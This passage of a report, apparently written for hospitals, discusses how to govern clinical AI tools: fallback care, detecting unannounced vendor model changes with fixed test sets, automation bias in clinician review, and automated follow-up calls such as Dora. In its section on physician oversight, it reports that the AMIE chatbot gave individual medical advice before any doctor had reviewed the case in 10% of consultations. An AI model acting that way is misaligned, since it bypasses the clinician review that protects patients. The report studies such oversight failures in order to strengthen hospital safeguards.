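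Hospitals need to plan fallback care before launch, because staff get used to the tool. One Mayo algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck for three-dimensional images. When it fails, specialists draw the outlines from scratch, and the median time to finish a case rises from 19 minutes to 44. A radiology department that suspends a head-bleed tool needs another way to put urgent scans first, such as a call from the emergency doctor, and a maximum waiting time for the rest. If software has taken over phone calls to patients and the nurses who used to make them have moved to other work, the hospital may have nobody to make the calls when it switches the software off.

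## Detecting changes the vendor makes to the model or its infrastructure

When a tool gets worse and the hospital finds no cause in its own scanners, patients or data feeds, the vendor may have changed the tool. The hospital can often check this without asking the vendor by repeatedly running the same stored cases, called a fixed test set, through the tool. If the answers change, the tool has probably changed.

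A fixed test set detects only changes that alter the tool's answers. A vendor can move patient data to another country or hire a new data storage company without affecting those answers. The hospital has to rely on the vendor or an outside auditor to tell it about such changes.

### What can change

A clinical tool often combines parts from several companies. Chauhan (2026), in *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)*, describes the companies behind an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The scribe sends the audio to another company's transcription engine, passes the text to a large language model in the cloud, and sends usage data to an analytics firm. Any of these companies can update its part, possibly without the scribe's vendor noticing.

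| What changes | Effect on the tool's answers | How the hospital can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, after retraining | Usually changes some | Fixed test set |
| Alert threshold | Changes flags but not scores | Fixed test set |
| Preprocessing, such as resizing the image | Often small changes | Fixed test set, especially if the tool gives a score |
| Underlying language model or speech recogniser, including a switch of supplier | Usually changes some | Repeated runs of stored cases |
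| Prompts and guardrails (the standing instructions and filters around a language model) | Usually changes some | Repeated runs of stored cases |
| Screen layout or processing speed | Rarely any | Staff notice it |
| Cloud host | None, or tiny rounding differences | Vendor or auditor |
| Data location | None | Vendor or auditor |
| Subcontractor that only stores or handles data | None | Vendor or auditor |

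Tools built on language models probably change most often. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University points to their frequent model revisions and recommends that health systems automate recurring performance checks.

### Updates that changed what a score meant

The best-documented cases of disruptive updates come from software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The software scores each X-ray, and the screening programme chooses a threshold above which people have their sputum tested. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) tested three successive versions of one product on X-rays from 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis.

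| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| People sent for testing at a threshold of 40 | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| Confirmed cases missed at a threshold of 40 | 20 | 11 | 33 |
| Threshold that came closest to a radiologist's sensitivity | 40 | 47 | 20 |

A clinic that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would have missed three times as many cases. It would also have sent far fewer people for testing, which might have looked like an improvement. The AUC barely moved because the update mainly changed the scale of the scores, not how they ranked patients. The study tested sputum only from people who had symptoms or scored above 25 on version 5, which probably makes version 5 look somewhat better than it was.

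In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran an older and a newer version of the software on what was in effect a fixed test set of 2,708 stored X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City, each with a sputum result. At the old threshold, the new version found 270 of the 280 people with tuberculosis instead of 253, but it also raised 553 more false alarms, or about 33 for each extra case. Specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. When the researchers raised the threshold so that the new version again found 253 cases, it was no more accurate than the old one. The new version did rank older men with a history of tuberculosis better, with an AUC of 0.72 instead of 0.63.

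Each of these updates had a new version number, but developers treated the changes inside the software as proprietary, so users could not tell whether an update had only made the software faster or had introduced a new model. Codlin and colleagues point out that programmes could quickly adopt updates that affect only speed or the user interface if developers identified them.

Some updates change a product's behavior much less. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* found that two versions of a third product, qXR, behaved fairly similarly, but recommends evaluating each new version as a new product. *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends treating an update as a change to a clinical intervention. The hospital would stay on a fixed version, run the new one alongside it with the results hidden, reset the threshold, and have a plan for returning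 to the old version.

### Building and running a fixed test set

For a head-bleed tool, the hospital could proceed like this:

1. Choose about 500 scans from the local test, because radiologists have already agreed on the right answers. Include obvious bleeds, small and old ones, look-alikes such as calcifications, and normal scans, from every scanner in use.
2. Save each scan exactly as the tool received it.
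3. Run the whole set twice on the first day. If the two runs differ, the tool's output is variable and the hospital needs repeated runs to establish a baseline.
4. Store every answer with the score (if there is one), the version number and the date.
5. Rerun the set every month and after every notice from the vendor. With monthly runs, the hospital would find an unannounced change about two weeks after it happened, on average.
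6. Compare the answers scan by scan. If an update catches five new bleeds and loses five others, the sensitivity stays the same although ten answers have changed.
7. Send any differences to the radiology lead for the tool, who asks the vendor in writing what changed and checks the new answers against the agreed ones. The lead then decides whether to accept the update, ask for a new threshold, return to the old version or suspend the tool.

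The chance that the set reveals a change is:

chance of at least one changed answer = 1 − (1 − share of answers that change)^(number of cases)

| Cases in the set | Change affects 5% of answers | 1% of answers | 0.1% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

With 500 cases, the hospital will almost certainly notice a change that flips 1% of answers, but it is more likely than not to miss one that flips 0.1%. In a department with 1,000 scans a week, a 0.1% change alters about one answer a week. Large changes can be found with far fewer cases. The Lunit update changed at least 21% of the flags at the old threshold, so 20 X-rays picked at random from that library would have revealed it 99% of the time.

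These figures apply if the model's answers are as likely to change on the stored cases as on everyday ones. Answers change more easily on borderline cases, so a set with many borderline cases detects changes better but overstates how many everyday answers have changed. A change confined to one rare type of bleed will go unnoticed if the set doesn't contain that type.

If the tool gives a score, rerunning the same few dozen cases may be enough to detect a change, because retraining usually shifts most scores at least slightly. The pattern of differences also suggests a cause. If the scores are identical but some flags differ, the vendor has probably moved the threshold. If every score shifts a little in the same direction, a change in preprocessing is a likely cause. If the scores rank the patients differently, the vendor has probably replaced or retrained the model.

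Detecting a change takes far fewer cases than judging whether it made the model better or worse. If 1% of 500 answers change, the hospital has only five cases to compare, and three new errors and two corrections wouldn't show that the new version is worse. To find out, the hospital would need to repeat part of its local test. It would also need a representative sample to choose a new threshold. Codlin and colleagues couldn't use their library for this because it contained too few people with normal X-rays.

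A fixed test set also helps explain an alarm from a control chart. If the tool starts flagging more live scans but gives the same answers on the test set, the cause is probably a change in the hospital's patients, scanners or data feeds.

### Tools that answer differently each time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same transcript can produce a different summary on each run. A single different summary therefore doesn't show that the vendor changed the tool. To detect a change, the hospital first has to measure how much the summaries vary when the tool stays the same.

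Suppose a hospital stores 200 transcripts of follow-up calls, and the software decides for each whether to alert a nurse. In the first week, the hospital runs the set repeatedly and finds that two runs disagree on an average of 8 transcripts (4%). Chance alone would produce 17 or more disagreements in only about one comparison in 300, so the hospital investigates if a later comparison shows at least 17.

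If an update then changes a further 5% of the decisions, a rerun will show about 18 disagreements on average, and the number of disagreements will reach the hospital's limit a little under two-thirds of the time. If the update changes only 1%, the number will reach the limit about one time in 40. If the tool always gave the same answer to the same input, the hospital would detect that 1% change 87% of the time with 200 cases.

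Running each transcript ten times before an update and ten times after makes changes easier to detect. If a transcript triggered an alert in all ten earlier runs but only four of the later ones, something has almost certainly changed. The hospital should also keep some transcripts that must always trigger an alert, such as one in which a patient reports a bleed. If the software misses one of these even once, the hospital should act, whether or not the vendor has changed anything.

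Summaries need a different comparison, because two good ones rarely use the same words. The hospital can check whether each version lists the same medicines, doses and symptoms.

Chauhan advises buyers to ask whether they can stay on a pinned version, which the vendor keeps unchanged, while they consider an update. Staying on it gives the hospital time to test the update, but the vendor can't offer the pinned version indefinitely if the company behind the language model withdraws old versions.

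### Products that cannot take stored cases

A deterioration score takes its data from the live patient record. To rerun the score on a stored patient's data, the hospital needs a copy of the record system that supplies each result in the original order and at the original time. Some hospitals have a test copy that can do this, but it may run a different version of the tool from the live system, so the hospital should compare the version numbers first.

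Automated calls are even harder to test, because a recording can't answer follow-up questions. Staff can act out scripted calls, but each performance will differ slightly, which adds to the normal variation in results.

Imaging tools usually accept stored scans, but the software may reject a scan with an old date, or return the saved answer for one it has already processed, which would hide any change. Giving each copy a new identification number and a current date should solve both problems. The hospital must also keep the resulting alerts off clinicians' phones.

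Cost or licence terms may also prevent a hospital from running its own cases, since some vendors charge for each scan. If the hospital can't run them, it can ask the vendor to do so on each new version and return the answers, though this is weaker evidence because the vendor controls the test. Otherwise the hospital has to monitor live results, which takes longer and makes it hard to separate the effects of the vendor's changes from those of its own.

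### How US and EU regulators handle updates

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, in the US, a manufacturer generally needs a further submission to the FDA for a change made after sale. For most cleared devices, the requirement covers changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, FDA guidance refers to the manufacturer's duty to document them in its own records, which hospitals don't normally see.

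The main exception to the new submission requirement is a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, their risks, and the tests each change must pass. It can cover retraining on new data and changes the software makes automatically.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, gives the example of a device that highlights possible cancers. The device's plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to work faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. Such a plan could allow a small loss of accuracy, depending on where the manufacturer sets those levels.

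The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current edition August 2025) recommends that a device's labelling mention its change control plan. As changes are made, it recommends updating the labelling to describe them, the device's current performance and how users will be told about updates, for example through a version history. It also recommends that public summaries list the planned changes. The guidance is not binding, but the law allows the FDA to require labelling and some notices for a particular device.

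*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 of which had a predetermined change control plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 74% of the plans described how the company would notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on messages in the software, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes, with some using several methods. A hospital that never rechecks the instructions after purchase could easily miss an update.

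If a product has a predetermined change control plan, the plan's public summary is worth reading. The summary for Clarius OB AI, which takes measurements from pregnancy ultrasounds, describes four planned changes, the reasons for them, and the tests they must pass, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

A plan can also set a demanding standard. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. These requirements protect well against a worse product, but they don't show how the update will perform on one hospital's patients.

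Software outside device law, which often includes AI scribes, gets no such review. Its customers hear about changes only if the vendor chooses to tell them or the contract requires it.

In the EU, an update may count as a significant change under device law or a substantial modification under the AI Act. Either can require a new conformity assessment. The AI Act exempts changes that the vendor defined in advance and documented at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be. The paper also finds that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in device law, so a vendor could have to assess one update under two different tests.

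In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to device law too. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the proposal was still under negotiation in late August 2026, and that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell AI devices with fixed models. One of the researchers works for the device maker Philips, and manufacturers would benefit from easier updates. A fixed model spares the hospital some surprises, but it can't adapt when patients or scanners change.

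The AI Act will require the vendor's instructions to describe planned changes, but the descriptions won't necessarily include dates. A contract clause requiring notice is therefore still the most dependable way for the hospital to learn when any change will take effect.

### Changes that leave the answers alone

Test cases will not show where the vendor stores a scan, which companies can open it, or whether the vendor uses it to train other models. The hospital's network staff can see the address the scans are sent to, but the vendor can then pass them to another company or country without leaving any trace in the hospital's systems.

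Vendors can attest to these facts in writing. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests asking for an inventory of suppliers, an AI bill of materials that details the tool's own components, and an explanation of how the vendor checks its suppliers. Chauhan would add a list naming every company that handles patient data and exactly what each receives. A hospital should ask for the bill of materials and this list again each year, and whenever another company buys the vendor, since new owners often move systems to their own cloud.

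An outside auditor can check some of the vendor's claims, often through a SOC 2 Type II report, in which the auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a past period. The hospital should read the report itself instead of relying on the SOC 2 logo, because the vendor chooses which systems it covers and can leave subcontractors out. The report also wouldn't show later changes, such as a move to a new cloud host the day after the period ended. The Council warns against relying only on questionnaires and security certifications, because they may not cover risks specific to AI.

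A hospital that runs the tool on its own server can check much more for itself. It can block outgoing connections the tool doesn't need, and it can refuse remote access so that updates have to go through its own IT staff. The hospital then has to maintain the server and install security patches promptly. This option isn't available for every product, and usually not for tools that depend on a language model in another company's cloud.

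## Clinician review of the tool's outputs

With most clinical AI tools, a doctor or nurse sees the output before anyone acts on it. Hospitals point to this review as their main safeguard, and Article 26 of the AI Act will require them to assign competent people to it. Reviewers don't need access to the model, but they protect patients only if they notice wrong answers and do something about them.

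*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without that control creates an illusion of human oversight.

### What a reviewer needs

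A reviewer needs to see the output early enough to act on it. The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the tool, the ability and time to judge the output, and the authority to reject it. The hospital controls most of these conditions, but not all.

| Condition | What the hospital controls | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Output arrives in time | Who is on duty, and what they open first | Reliable delivery, and no automatic action before the review |
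| Independent evidence | Access to scans, records and patients | The recording, if the vendor's software made the call |
| Ability to judge | Choice and training of reviewers, and local figures on the tool's errors | Known limits, and errors found at other hospitals |
| Time | Staffing and workload | Nothing |
| Authority to reject | Who can overrule the tool, and who settles disagreements | A control that stops or changes the output |

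A head-bleed alert meets these conditions well because the radiologist has the full scan and years of practice reading such scans. Review can't help with a bleed the tool misses, because there is no alert to check.

Clinicians have less independent evidence for checking generated text than for checking other outputs. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* points out that clinicians who use AI scribes must detect omissions and shifts of emphasis that may not be apparent from the text itself. A doctor who was in the room can compare the note with what they remember. A nurse who reads the summary of an automated call did not hear the call, so if the vendor deletes the recording, the nurse can check only whether the summary sounds plausible.

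Hospitals sometimes neglect the conditions for clinician review that are entirely within their control. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* presents a checklist based on experience with AI in the English health service, where recurring problems included unclear routes for handling disagreements between clinicians and the tool. Applying the checklist to two past deployments showed that staff preparation was less complete at launch than procurement and information governance. Two deployments are too few to generalise from, but the pattern is plausible because contracts and data protection have their own departments.

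### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers measure automation bias by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known example, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Beside each image they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

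| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. No hospital would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so the drop in accuracy may not be the same size in practice.

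Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of acute breathing failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were, and without AI they were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they used a reasonably accurate model and fell by 11.3 points when they used a deliberately biased one.

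Later trials tested language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, recruited doctors who had taken a course on using AI critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which doctors had received the errors. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

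The training therefore did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice, though the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without training. The 14-point difference also combines two effects, because the doctors given flawed advice lost the help that good advice gives, and some may have followed the errors. To separate these effects, a study would have to measure how often doctors make the same mistakes without advice.

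*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as an AI, with and without seeing its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but random assignment determined whether the doctor saw them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw it and 38.8% if they didn't. Much of the apparent blind trust was therefore ordinary error on hard cases. The 17-point difference could be due to chance in a study this small (P = 0.09).

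Overall, the doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors working without it weren't allowed any reference tools, so the comparison exaggerates its benefit. At least one of the researchers lists the assistant's manufacturer as an affiliation.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice again made people less accurate than they were alone. It also reports that people defer to a tool more when its output is harder to check. If so, a nurse without the call recording is the reviewer most likely to accept a bad summary.

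### Whether explanations and prompts help

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without these explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong answers.

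Explanations in words have done better in at least one experiment. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned radiologists to work without a model or with one of three kinds of output. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were about 12 percentage points more accurate than those without a model, and about 7 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. A list of possible diagnoses did no better than the diagnosis alone. The reasoning may have helped because radiologists can check it against the image. But these results average over cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so they do not prove that reasoning protects doctors when the model is wrong.

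The vendor decides whether a tool provides explanations, but the hospital has more say over when clinicians see its output. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends having clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the tool's recommendation, and reports that this reduces overreliance without reducing accuracy. This approach suits tools that give a second opinion, but it can't work for head-bleed triage, where the alert has to come before a clinician reads the scan.

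The same framework treats trust in a negative output as a separate problem and proposes that the software display the estimated miss rate for patients like the one being assessed. Most hospitals can't change what a vendor's software displays, but they can tell radiologists during training how many bleeds the tool missed in the local test, for example 11 of 98.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registered trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, tests two nudges together. Doctors see the model's overall accuracy at the start, then a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. A hospital could supply the accuracy figure from its own test, but the confidence signal would usually have to come from the vendor.

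### What full review costs

Suppose a hospital's automated calls and scribes produce 400 outputs a day, and a clinician needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 13 hours and 20 minutes a day, or nearly 4,900 hours a year, which is the work of about three full-time clinicians. If the hospital sets aside only one hour a day, the clinician has nine seconds for each output, but the log will still show that a clinician reviewed all 400.

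The value of this review depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 2% of outputs contain a serious error and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, they catch between five and six a day and spend about 2 hours and 20 minutes of clinician time per serious error caught. That may be time well spent when the error involves a patient on blood thinners who reported a bleed, but it is a poor use of a nurse's time to correct appointment times.

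*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, argues that reviewing every message is impractical and leads to errors through fatigue, while occasional unplanned review is likely to miss important failures. It advises clinicians to ask how often people review conversations, how they choose which ones to review, and what happens when they find a problem. Review findings should also lead to changes in the tool. The hospital again depends on the vendor for these changes, because it can collect the errors but usually can't alter the model.

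Some services check every reply. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, for which a physician has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Staff for another chatbot, Therabot, monitor all responses and contact the patient if one is inappropriate. Either method can limit the harm from a bad reply, but neither necessarily stops the patient from reading it first.

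It makes more sense for a hospital with limited staff to match the review to the risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, suggests that auditing administrative outputs afterwards may be enough, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need a check beforehand. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar proposal from the legal scholar Nicholson Price. He argues that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded settings, have little capacity for careful oversight, so hospitals should give them clear and limited reviewing roles, with training and support.

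### Holding back advice until a clinician signs

A tool can also collect information from patients but withhold advice until a clinician approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tests this approach with AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google. AMIE interviews the patient by text while a second AI component screens each reply for individual medical advice. AMIE then writes a clinical note and a draft message with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A doctor reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up. The paper calls this asynchronous oversight because the doctor can review the case after the conversation has ended.

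Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE, early-career doctors, and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants each interviewed them under the same rules. The overseeing doctors didn't know which group had done each interview. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the mixed group. Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less doctor time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

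The review added much less than the interview did. The overseers approved AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios, but a hospital could not tell from that rate how good the review was. Their edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Independent doctors judged the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of the cases. When they disagreed, it was most often because they thought the notes needed different edits.

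Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates clinicians, because the doctors were working with actors, a new interface and an unfamiliar way of supervising. The raters also found that the safeguard failed in 10% of AMIE's consultations, when AMIE gave individual medical advice before any doctor saw the case.

A hospital can use this design only if the product can hold its output, so it should ask about this before buying. The design suits automated calls well, since most findings can wait a few hours for a nurse. The software should still pass any sign of an emergency to a person immediately.

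### Testing the reviewers

A hospital can measure how well its clinicians catch errors by giving them a simulated worklist with known errors planted in it. For call summaries, someone edits accurate summaries to remove an allergy or change a dose. For head scans, the hospital can replay real misses and false alarms from its local test, with the output the tool gave at the time. The hospital doesn't need the vendor's labelling rules or model for this, though it may need the vendor's test environment to make a realistic copy of the alert screen.

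If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The real rate could also be lower if the 50 errors are split among a few reviewers, because one careless person can account for several misses. Five errors per reviewer are far too few to rank individuals, and staff will be more willing to take part if the hospital promises not to rank them.

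The worklist must also contain plenty of correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. In this invented example, two teams each review 500 outputs, 50 of which contain planted errors.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected | 35 of 50 (70%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Sound outputs rejected | 27 of 450 (6%) | 52 of 450 (12%) |
| Override rate | 62 of 500 (12.4%) | 62 of 500 (12.4%) |

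In ordinary use, the hospital would see only the override rate and could not tell which team was catching the errors.

Reviewers will miss some planted errors because the case is hard, as the unassisted doctors did in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues. The hospital can measure this by giving half the reviewers the same cases without the tool's output. If they get 45 of the 50 right and the reviewers with the output get 35, the output is probably misleading people, and changing when or how they see it might help. If both groups get 35, training or better evidence is more likely to help.

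Reviewers probably catch a larger share of errors in planted-error tests than in practice. They know they are being tested, and one output in ten is wrong, compared with perhaps one in 50 in practice. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Mixing a few test cases into the everyday worklist would be more realistic, but it takes time from real patients and risks a fictional case entering someone's record.

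Testing reviewers with planted errors works best for revealing large problems. A hospital would need about 290 planted errors in each round to distinguish reviewers who catch 70% of errors from those who catch 80%.

### Whether review continues after launch

Clinician review can also decline once a tool is in routine use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil's short news item doesn't name the review, so the review's methods are hard to check. The item's claim that oversight "vanishes" at launch goes too far, since a study about something else might not mention continuing oversight, and the Mayo Clinic has staff who report and investigate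 errors in its imaging algorithms.

A survey of American clinicians suggests that few would know what their hospital expects of them when they review a tool's output. TechTarget's *Survey* describes a March 2026 poll of 355 doctors and nurses, in which 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those who knew of a policy, 35% knew of guidelines on checking the accuracy of AI output, and 22% knew of a policy dividing responsibilities between clinicians and AI tools. Roughly one in ten of all the clinicians polled therefore knew of guidelines on checking accuracy. Wolters Kluwer, which published the poll, sells information products to hospitals.

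### Protection for patients or for the vendor

Critics say that clinician review mainly shifts blame to the clinician. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI makes a prescribing decision and a doctor signs it, the doctor is liable for a decision he or she had no real means of checking. The 136 American prescribers surveyed for the paper assigned more responsibility for harm to organisations than to individuals, but accepted more themselves when the software had referred the case to them and indicated its uncertainty. Prescribers have an obvious interest in this answer, but the distinction is reasonable.

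Clinicians can also fail to pass on what the tool gets right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, which suggests that a doctor's involvement made the answers worse.

Written cases favour the model, however, because somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. On a ward, the clinician can have facts that the tool doesn't, from examining the patient, noticing that a blood sample came from the wrong person, or knowing that the family reported a fall. Even imperfect review is useful when the alternative is sending every output straight to patients. If reviewers catch 70% of serious errors in call summaries, only 30% remain, though patients could still be worse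 off if the summaries replace a nurse who would have made fewer errors.

The case for review is therefore strong where the hospital meets all five conditions, as it usually can when a radiologist checks a head-bleed alert. The critics are right about cases where one clinician has an hour to review 400 summaries. The hospital should then check a sample small enough to review properly, and treat the other summaries as unreviewed when it assesses the risk to patients.

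## Automated follow-up calls and the patients they wrongly reassure

Automated follow-up calls often lack the human check that head scans get from a radiologist, who eventually reads every scan whether or not the software flags it. If the software on a call finds no cause for concern, the hospital may discharge the patient without anyone speaking to them again. A mistake then stays hidden until the patient gets worse and seeks help, perhaps somewhere else.

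*Automated conversational agents for post-intervention follow-up* (Geoghegan, Scarborough and colleagues, 2021) found ten studies of chatbots that followed up patients after treatment, none of which had examined patient safety. The evidence is better now, particularly for Dora, a telephone assistant from the British company Ufonia. Dora calls patients after cataract surgery, in which a surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. Oxford University Hospitals has made Dora the default way to assess patients after the operation.

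### How Dora and LOLA work

Dora rings about three weeks after a routine operation, and tries again at other times and on other numbers if nobody answers. It checks the patient's identity, asks about five symptoms (redness, pain, poor vision, flashing lights, and floaters, which are specks drifting across the field of view), and takes the patient's questions. Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, describe how the Dutch version, which Ufonia adapted from the English one, handles each reply:

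1. Speech recognition turns the reply into text, which the Dutch version then translates into English.
2. A trained classifier assigns the text to one of a fixed set of meanings, such as "red eye", with a confidence score. If the score is too low, the software asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to twice.
3. The software records the symptom as absent, present but not clinically significant, present and significant, or unclear.
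4. A fixed rule combines the results. A significant symptom, an unclear one, or a question the software can't answer leads to "potential concerns". Otherwise the result is "no concerns".

Ufonia's staff check some calls and can change the outcome before the hospital receives the result and a summary of the call. They checked at least 10% of calls during the first months of routine use at two NHS trusts, in Oxford and Buckinghamshire, according to *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026). A hospital clinician then rings patients with potential concerns within 48 hours. For the others, the clinician reads the summary and either discharges them or lists them for surgery on the second eye.

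Santamaría and colleagues used LOLA, a voice assistant made by the Spanish company Tucuvi, for patients on blood thinners. It works broadly like Dora, but it calls every month, for a little over three minutes on average, and the hospital's blood specialists wrote its questions and alert rules. A hospital that buys Dora gets questions and rules that Ufonia developed with clinicians.

*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes Dora as a class I device, the UK's lowest risk class. Manufacturers generally certify their own class I products, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an outside body has examined the evidence on missed patients. Santamaría and colleagues describe LOLA as a medical device. A hospital can find LOLA's class in the vendor's declaration of conformity, and that class affects whether the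 AI Act's high-risk duties will apply. A certificate for the product may not cover alert rules that a hospital writes itself.

### Replacing the script with a language model

The scripted version of Dora can only say sentences from a finite list, so a bilingual clinician could check every Dutch sentence before the trial in the Netherlands. Sevgi and colleagues are preparing a trial in ten languages at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, in which a large language model will hold the conversation. The fixed rule will still decide which patients need review.

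A fixed rule always gives the same outcome for the same five symptom results, but it can't correct a symptom that the language model has recorded wrongly. Suppose a patient mentions a shadow at the side of her vision but blames her new glasses. If the model records her vision as satisfactory, the rule will clear her.

The change may also weaken a safeguard. The scripted version flags any patient whose question it can't answer, but a language model can produce an answer to almost anything, so it might flag fewer patients for a clinician and give some patients wrong advice. Ufonia could prevent this by limiting the questions the model may answer, and a hospital should ask whether it has.

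A hospital that can't see inside the model can still ask for the short rule that turns recorded symptoms into a call result. Wanten and colleagues published the flowchart for the Dutch version. Staff can use it to work out the correct result of any call from the five recorded symptoms, then listen to the call to check that those symptoms match what the patient said. The hospital can also use stored transcripts to test how a new model interprets answers, but not how well it asks questions.

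### What the evaluations could detect

Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, tested the first version, Dora R1, on 202 patients in Oxford and London. An ophthalmologist listened to each call live and decided independently whether the patient needed further review. Dora and the ophthalmologist both made a decision in 195 calls.

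| | Ophthalmologist: review | Ophthalmologist: discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Dora: review | 60 | 18 |
| Dora: discharge | 4 | 113 |

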